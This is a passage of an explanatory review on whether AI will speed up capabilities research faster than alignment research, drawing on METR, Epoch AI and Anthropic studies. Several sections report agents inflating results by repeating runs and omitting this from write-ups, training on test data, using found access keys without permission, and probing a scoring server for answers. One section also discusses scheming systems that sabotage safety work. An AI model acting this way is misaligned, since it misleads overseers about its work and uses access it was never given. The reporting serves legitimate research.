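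The ratings are uncertain too. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a self-described rough ranking of safety fields, gives interpretability five out of five for feedback because researchers can alter something inside a model and see whether its output changes as predicted. Wehner gives interpretability less than four out of ten for feedback. If he had given it ten, its overall score would have risen from 5.53 to 7.31, the second highest. Both rankings rate feedback in alignment theory as very poor.

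Adding the factors up is also a problem because a high rating on one can make up for a low rating on another. Alignment theory gets 25 of its 34.8 weighted points from needing no computing power, but a field that could use unlimited labour gains nothing from AI that can't do the work. It may make more sense to average the other six factors, then multiply that average by the computing rating. With that method, the safety areas average 31.5 and the capabilities areas 32.9, so the lead falls from 24% to 4%. Pre-training algorithms and alignment theory come last, the first because computing power is scarce and the second because AI would be poor at the work.

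So the model is weak evidence that capabilities research as a whole will speed up first. It is stronger evidence about particular areas. Agent scaffolding and training efficiency have the two highest scores whether one adds or multiplies the ratings, and alignment theory is always near the bottom. Someone who accepts Wehner's ratings should expect some capabilities work to speed up early and alignment theory to speed up late, but should not be confident about the average.

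### Computing power or labour

Since so much depends on computing, it matters whether a shortage of it would hold capabilities research back. Suppose a company suddenly gained thousands of capable AI researchers but no new chips. Its research would speed up if it had been short of people, but if it had been short of chips, the new researchers would mostly wait for their experiments to run.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort F that a company gets from computing power K and labour L:

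F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ sets the relative importance of computing power. Suppose the two inputs are equally important and labour grows tenfold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2.58, research effort grows about 4.6 times. If σ is 0.5, it grows 1.8 times, and no amount of extra labour could do more than double it. If σ is zero, it doesn't grow at all.

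Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the ratio of computing power to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace computing power quite easily. But frontier models grew enormously over those years, so an experiment close to the size of the best models needed far more computing power. When they used how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

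The data can't show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because the only figure they had was for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption, which amounts to holding the number of near-frontier experiments constant, could make the second estimate badly wrong.

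Later work has left the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour as one possible bottleneck, and computing power for experiments, for running AI models and for training as separate ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves shortages of computing power for experiments and training to future research.

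If the lower estimate is right, automation would help capabilities research much less, and safety research could pull ahead, as in Wehner's second scenario. Whitfill and Wu find that, under this estimate, AI could set off explosive progress without more chips only if algorithmic improvements got easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible. A weight of 5.4 on computing would then look reasonable.

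Some safety research also needs a lot of computing power, since a complete map of the concepts inside a large model could take more than training the model did. AI systems that do research run on chips too, so a company has to divide its supply between running them and running their experiments. Wehner notes that extra labour could reduce the shortage through better-designed experiments and more efficient training.

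A more serious limit is the work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research tasks complement one another, so the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. Even if AI did 80% of a field's work instantly, the field would move only five times faster if people did the other 20% at the old pace. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. If AI stays poor at the parts of alignment research that require judgement, those parts will limit how fast the field moves, however much labour it could otherwise use.

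### Engineering, insight, data and the length of tasks

AI systems are currently better at engineering than at coming up with new ideas, and Wehner's ratings suggest that safety research depends more on new ideas than capabilities research does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research on their own. But projects within a field also differ in how much they depend on new ideas. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher concludes that the speedup depends mostly on how conceptual or empirical the work is. The researcher's own projects were more conceptual than most, so the average speedup in safety research could be larger than the one the researcher reports.

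Capabilities research can depend on insight too. A commenter on Wehner's forecast pointed out that his five capabilities areas all improve the current kind of language model. They leave out discoveries such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if more powerful AI came from a different kind of system. Progress in both fields would then depend on new ideas, and the gap would be smaller.

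Data also favours capabilities research, because safety research has fewer papers and less open code for models to learn from. But Wehner gives this factor so little weight that it hardly affects his result.

He rates the two kinds of research about equal on task length, but this could change in safety's favour as AI improves. To find out whether a new training method makes an agent better at week-long tasks, a developer may have to let the agent work for a week. Engineers who make training cheaper can avoid this because they only have to check that a model is as good as before, and those who work on pre-training can measure how well it predicts text. Other developers will need quicker tests that stand in for the real ones. Many safety experiments, such as checking whether a model lies in a short conversation, take minutes. Safety researchers would then get answers sooner, but still only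 about proxies for alignment.

### What companies want

Commercial incentives favour capabilities research. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and sees little point yet in automating anything else except to raise or earn money. It says coding agents were basically the only competent agents in 2025 because companies had concentrated on engineering.

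Some safety research benefits from the same incentives. An agent that ignores instructions or cheats on its work is a bad product, so companies have reason to pay for research that prevents this. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* gives scalable oversight full marks for incentive, on the grounds that companies need it to automate other research. Wehner gives it only four out of ten. Both rankings rate the incentive for theoretical work as low, so commercial pressure may help most with failures that customers notice.

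Companies could also fail to use their AI systems' ability to do alignment research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will become more productive simply because AI becomes more capable, which some forecasters have relied on to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. If the paper is right, institutions would first have to build up their capacity for automated alignment research, and an AI equally good at alignment and capabilities research could still speed up capabilities research much more.

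The gap in research speedup can therefore differ from the gap in ability. Feedback, data and the need for insight affect which tasks an AI system is good at. Computing power and institutional capacity affect how much progress a field gets from a system with given abilities. Incentives affect both the system's abilities and the progress a field gets from them.

### Systems that hold back on safety work

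A scheming system, one that strategically pursues a hidden objective, would have a particular reason to do safety research badly, since good research might expose or correct it. It could withhold its best ideas or sabotage experiments while working normally on other tasks, which would mainly slow safety research.

Wehner's ratings for safety and capabilities differ most on scheming (1.2 versus 8.6), but he gives this factor a weight of only 0.4, as a compromise between two cases. If AI systems don't scheme, the factor drops out and the lead of capabilities research falls from 1.24 to 0.94. If they do scheme, and scheming matters as much as feedback, the lead roughly doubles to 2.45. Wehner thinks people might still get some useful work out of scheming systems, but with more difficulty.

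Scheming would also make the feedback problem worse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, researchers may not be able to tell whether safety is improving. This is less of a problem for attempts to make training cheaper, because the company can see how much it spends.

### The case that the skills rise together

All these forces widen the gap between the two fields, but both fields need people who can write code, run experiments and understand machine learning. Because of this overlap, Cotton-Barratt expects AI to become capable of empirical work in both at about the same time. A commenter on *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* goes further, predicting that all the safety fields will be automated at about the same time, once models gain the general ability to do broad, exploratory research. In the commenter's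 view, research requires a core of general skills plus knowledge of a particular topic, and models already have enough knowledge. The post's author replied that the core skills include handling fuzzy tasks and having truly new ideas, and that models will probably learn other research skills sooner.

Test scores give the commenter some support. Epoch AI, a research group, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The median was almost as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). So a model that does well on one kind of test usually does well on the others.

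Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for this pattern. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

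Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern. Claude models tended to be good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also found more than one dimension. Across 96 configurations of recent models, a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared by twelve benchmarks. But several factors were better than one at predicting a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis, at least with the statistical methods that predicted best.

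In a deep world, a gap would be unlikely to last, because whatever made AI better at designing AI would also make it better at aligning it. In a contingent world, somebody has to fund skill at alignment research separately, so companies' incentives matter much more.

Even very high correlations wouldn't show that the gap is small. Suppose each new model is better than the last at both capabilities and alignment research, but models reach expert level in capabilities research two years before they reach it in alignment research. The two skills would be almost perfectly correlated despite a dangerous two-year gap. Part of the correlation also comes from the passage of time. Zhu found that the dominant factor rose with models' release dates, and that adjusting for those dates lowered its share by about 15 percentage points.

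Benchmarks also include only tasks that somebody has found a way to score, so they can't show whether AI is improving equally fast at other tasks. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten measurable alignment failures, which suggests that the shared skills extend to alignment work that can be scored. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on that work, cautions that the results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The argument from shared skills is therefore stronger for empirical work than for the conceptual work that Wehner and others expect to lag.

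Methods that serve both fields, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, don't necessarily narrow the gap either, since they advance capabilities as well.

### Whether abler models behave more safely

The gap would matter less if AI systems became safer simply by becoming more capable, because there would be less alignment research to do. Whether that happens is a question about models' behavior, not their skill at safety research.

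In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to answer it. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks into one capabilities score, then checked how closely it correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including a test of ethical knowledge (82%) and one on common misconceptions (81%). They use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress.

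More capable models did worse on other safety measures. They were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, with a correlation of −67% between capability and resistance to this flattery. They also knew more that could help someone build weapons. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) had a weak negative correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

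The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The benchmarks counted include GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight. More capable models do better on it, as one would expect.

Newer studies of AI agents have mixed results. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks with many steps and found that more capable models were generally safer. But open-weight models, which anyone can download, still acted on unchecked assumptions and went along with users who steered them towards harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios. Across a larger set of 40 models,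 the second correlation weakened to −0.16, with enough uncertainty that the true value could be close to zero.

A model's developer seems to matter more to its safety than its capability does. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between developers, and that capability and safety had little consistent relationship among models from the same developer. They caution that their data included only a few models from each developer and that they can't establish the cause. But nothing in their results suggests that greater capability alone would stop a model from blackmailing people.

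## How well AI systems do capabilities research

By late 2026, AI was substantially speeding up capabilities research at Anthropic, the company where the evidence is strongest. But when researchers asked AI agents to invent a training method on their own, the agents failed and exaggerated their results. Both findings can be true, because AI can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace them.

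### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most published figures on AI's contribution to capabilities research come from AI companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has reported that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic also regularly tests how much faster a new model can make some training code run. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A company could also write far more code without its models improving any faster.

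METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

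Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. The public version leaves out estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

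Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research before METR had reached a conclusion. That check could have shown whether safety research was getting enough computing power to keep up. Without it, the assessment provides evidence only about capabilities research.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

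The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025 this score rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumed distribution of question difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

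The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The newest unreleased models make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

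METR's prior expectations make the result somewhat more convincing. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's analysis also came close to METR's. In August the company reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, a confidential version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

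METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's employees didn't agree on AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Much of the evidence behind the 80% figure is redacted, so outsiders have little basis for a more precise estimate.

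The twofold figure may not apply to research in general. Epoch AI separately found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had too little early data to rule one out.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

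She starts from the two main sources of better models: more training compute, and what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, meaning better algorithms and designs that get more out of the same compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, researchers have to find multipliers more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Suppose multipliers used to supply a share *s* of progress, and researchers now find them *m* times as fast. Then

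*sm* + (1 − *s*) = 2, so *m* = 1 + 1/*s*.

If multipliers supplied two thirds of earlier progress, *m* is 2.5, and if they supplied half, it is 3. Cotra estimates *m* at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding multipliers takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If AI speeds up only the labour, making discovery two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour.

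She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost to keep up the new pace. She estimates that after several months the necessary boost would be perhaps tenfold, though she stresses that it could be substantially more or less. She compares this to every researcher getting ten days for each calendar day. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

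In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's estimate but adds little support for it. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

The square-root formula is the most questionable part of the calculation. It is a special case of Whitfill and Wu's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between their two conflicting estimates. If the elasticity were 2.58, their higher estimate, researchers would need about 4.5 times as much labour to make discoveries 2.5 times as fast, compared with 6.25 times under Cotra's assumption. If it were 0.5, no amount of extra labour would be enough to reach that speed.

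METR's findings are also evidence against a severe shortage of computing power. If AI labour caused most of a twofold acceleration, Anthropic's researchers can't have spent all their extra time waiting for chips. This inference is weaker if the company greatly increased its computing power for experiments, or if AI helped it design experiments that needed less. But the findings still give some reason to doubt Wehner's second scenario, in which a shortage of computing power slows capabilities research while safety research pulls ahead.

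Cotra's most dramatic projection, which she calls the naive extrapolation, reaches superintelligence within a year. In it, faster researchers build better AI, which makes the researchers faster still, and the gains compound. The projection assumes that better scores on well-specified tasks keep making AI more useful for research, that this benefit grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, and that nothing else, such as computing power or human judgement, becomes the limit.

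*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That supports the last assumption, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. The evidence for an observed doubling is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a year of compounding.

### What a time horizon measures

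METR also tracks how long a task AI can complete, which it calls the time horizon. On METR's original plot, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. The 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

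To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *k* is how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a *k* of 1 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

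The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

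The professionals are also new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. An employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

Equal growth in the time horizon doesn't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. This makes recent growth easier to interpret than early growth, as long as the pattern continues for longer tasks.

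METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the November update added much longer tasks. It also added tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding, according to Newsroom America.

The original tasks were self-contained and had clear criteria that a program could check. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result is judged rather than only the parts a program can test. A longer time horizon is therefore strong evidence that AI can do more of the engineering in capabilities research, but weaker evidence that it has become better at choosing what to build.

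### Inventing a training method unaided

Epoch AI tested that ability more directly with InnovationEval, which measures whether AI can match a recent human discovery it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes.

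GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to one AI chip running for 125 days, to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results, and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answer.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the parts of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

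Both models made their results look better than they were. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance differences in their scores. This can make a useless method look good. For example, if luck typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points too high on average.

The transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. Either way, a person would have to check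 everything the agents reported, which reduces the time they save.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning that it had used an existing method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several experiments went badly, and presented a different change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

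InnovationEval has so far used only one discovery, SDPO. Researchers publish the ideas that work, so a typical human researcher given the same budget might also fail to find anything as good. The result shows that these models could not reliably replace the people who make such discoveries, but not how they compare with an average researcher. Owen and Bye think that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

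### Post-training a model to raise a score

Capabilities researchers also spend much of their time applying known methods, which requires less invention. *PostTrainBench* (Rank et al., 2026) tested whether agents could do this for post-training. Each agent was given a small language model with little training beyond pre-training, one benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on a single powerful chip. The full test pairs each of four such models with each of seven benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding, science and health.

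In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. Each agent was limited to ten hours on one chip, and the developers weren't, but the agent had to improve only one score, while the developers had to make models that were useful for many purposes. This narrower goal sometimes helped agents beat the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of Google's small Gemma models to 89% on a test of using software tools, which was better than Google's own version.

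Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training their own. Others found access keys for commercial AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. As in InnovationEval, the agents had a clear target but could still reach it in useless ways.

The March scores come from older agents, from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had used the same benchmark to compare Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with systems designed for post-training. One of those systems, AutoTrainess, gives the agent tools that incorporate human expertise about training. Developers can therefore make up for some of an agent's weaknesses without waiting for a better model.

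### How a laboratory can speed up without automated inventors

METR credits AI with most of a roughly twofold acceleration, but reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

One of those researchers said that in the meantime, AI lets people try far more ideas, whereas they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Suppose a researcher spends half a day choosing an idea and interpreting the result, and two days writing the code. If AI cuts the coding to a fifth of a day, the researcher can test an idea in 0.7 days instead of 2.5, or about 3.6 times as many ideas, even if the AI contributes no good ideas of its own. The gain will be smaller if the experiments have to wait for chips.

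An agent working alone has to get every important step right. If a project has six steps and the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, it will complete the project about 26% of the time (0.8^6). A researcher who uses the agent and corrects its mistakes along the way can still save most of the time the six steps would have taken. The same AI could therefore be very useful to a laboratory while failing at most projects it attempts alone.

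In November 2026, OpenAI published an account of how coding agents were changing its research, which showed a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Programmers can usually test such code, so a lack of feedback probably doesn't fully explain what AI still does badly.

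The models that companies use internally may also be better at invention than the ones Epoch AI tested. Anthropic's staff have access to unreleased models, and a company can use far more than 3,000 GPU-hours on a promising idea. This could explain some of the difference between the results, but METR saw data on Anthropic's unreleased models and still found no highly significant autonomous contributions.

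AI can therefore speed up capabilities research without inventing anything on its own. If it saves capabilities researchers more time than it saves alignment researchers, capabilities research can advance faster than alignment research even while people still choose the ideas.

Companies intend to automate more of the remaining work. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to work on under this definition, so such a system could exist even though agents complete fewer than half of much shorter tasks without help. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

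In the same month, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted by Mowshowitz, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. This forecast assumes that the work people still lead will be about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. If invention is among the last tasks to be automated, the final part of the trend could take much longer than the first.

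## How well AI systems do alignment research that can be scored

AI agents can already do some kinds of alignment research well, as long as a program can score the results. In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, agents developed training methods that scored higher than methods from human researchers. In both studies, people chose what the score would measure, and the agents tried to raise it. Carlsmith calls this "number go up" research. The studies therefore show how well AI does alignment research when it gets the kind of feedback capabilities researchers usually have.

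### Weak teachers and strong students

The first study, from April 2026, is about how people could train an AI smarter than themselves. Human trainers would make mistakes, rewarding some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones. Ideally, the AI would learn what they meant to teach rather than repeat their mistakes. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, so researchers use two language models. A weak model stands in for the human trainers and labels the training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels.

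*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced this setup, along with a measure of success called performance gap recovered (PGR). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which combines three test scores:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) ÷ (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak model's score after training on correct answers. *S* is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels. *C*, the ceiling, is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose *W* is 60% of test questions correct, *S* is 75%, and *C* is 80%. The PGR is then (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 1 means the weak model's labels worked as well as correct answers, and a PGR of 0 means the strong model scored no better than the weak one. The PGR is negative if the strong model scored worse.

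Calculating a PGR requires knowing the correct answers. A program can then score each attempt, which makes PGR a convenient target for automated research. But nobody could calculate a PGR for questions that only a superintelligence could answer, so researchers have to find methods on problems they can score and hope that the methods also work on problems without known answers.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

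The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested whether AI agents could find better methods on their own. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, both small enough for quick experiments. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which is better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

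They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The researchers kept the correct answers off the agents' machines, so an agent had to send its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents also shared findings and code. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

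The terms of the comparison favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, roughly a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents started with working code for those methods and were free to invent others. But the agents still did well for the money. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid safety researchers in its August study, $18,000 would buy 120 hours of human work, leaving nothing for computing power.

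Many of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on only the half of the examples that the teacher had labelled most confidently, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and achieved a PGR of 0.68. Wen and colleagues say that they had expected many of the successful directions to fail, and that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than devising them would have.

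The agents did best when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for studying a model's internal workings. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow made them perform worse. Agents that could plan for themselves tended to test an idea with a cheap experiment before starting a full training run. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas cheaply might make up for a lack of research taste, as Leike had also proposed. This only works if good ideas score higher than bad ones.

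### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The PGR of 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were using the test questions to choose among their methods. Wen and colleagues therefore took two methods the agents had discovered on the chat task and tried them on two new tasks, judging answers to math problems and judging code. They adjusted the methods' settings but not their designs.

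The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

The method was less successful in a test on Claude Sonnet 4 that used Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model's score by 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. The method estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be right, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrected the doubtful ones. In this test, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first.

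According to the technical account, the method that failed in production had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the winner's 0.97. The study therefore doesn't show whether the winning method would have worked on Sonnet 4, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that it had failed, and Anthropic's own summary also described the failed method as the agents' most effective. The study does support the researchers' warning that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

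Some of the shortcuts the agents exploited were unrelated to the research problem. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which worked. They also learned to group solutions by the AI model that wrote them and favour the groups that were usually correct.

Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change only one prediction and check whether its PGR went up. If it did, the new prediction was right. Agents did this for the questions they were least sure about.

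Anthropic detected these hacks and disqualified the results, but none of the researchers had predicted them. When the researchers patched the system, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Some hacks also passed a standard test for shortcuts, in which researchers try a method on harder or unfamiliar questions. For example, choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem often works on a harder exam too. For this reason, Wen and colleagues used only the chat task for the main search.

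### Training away ten alignment failures

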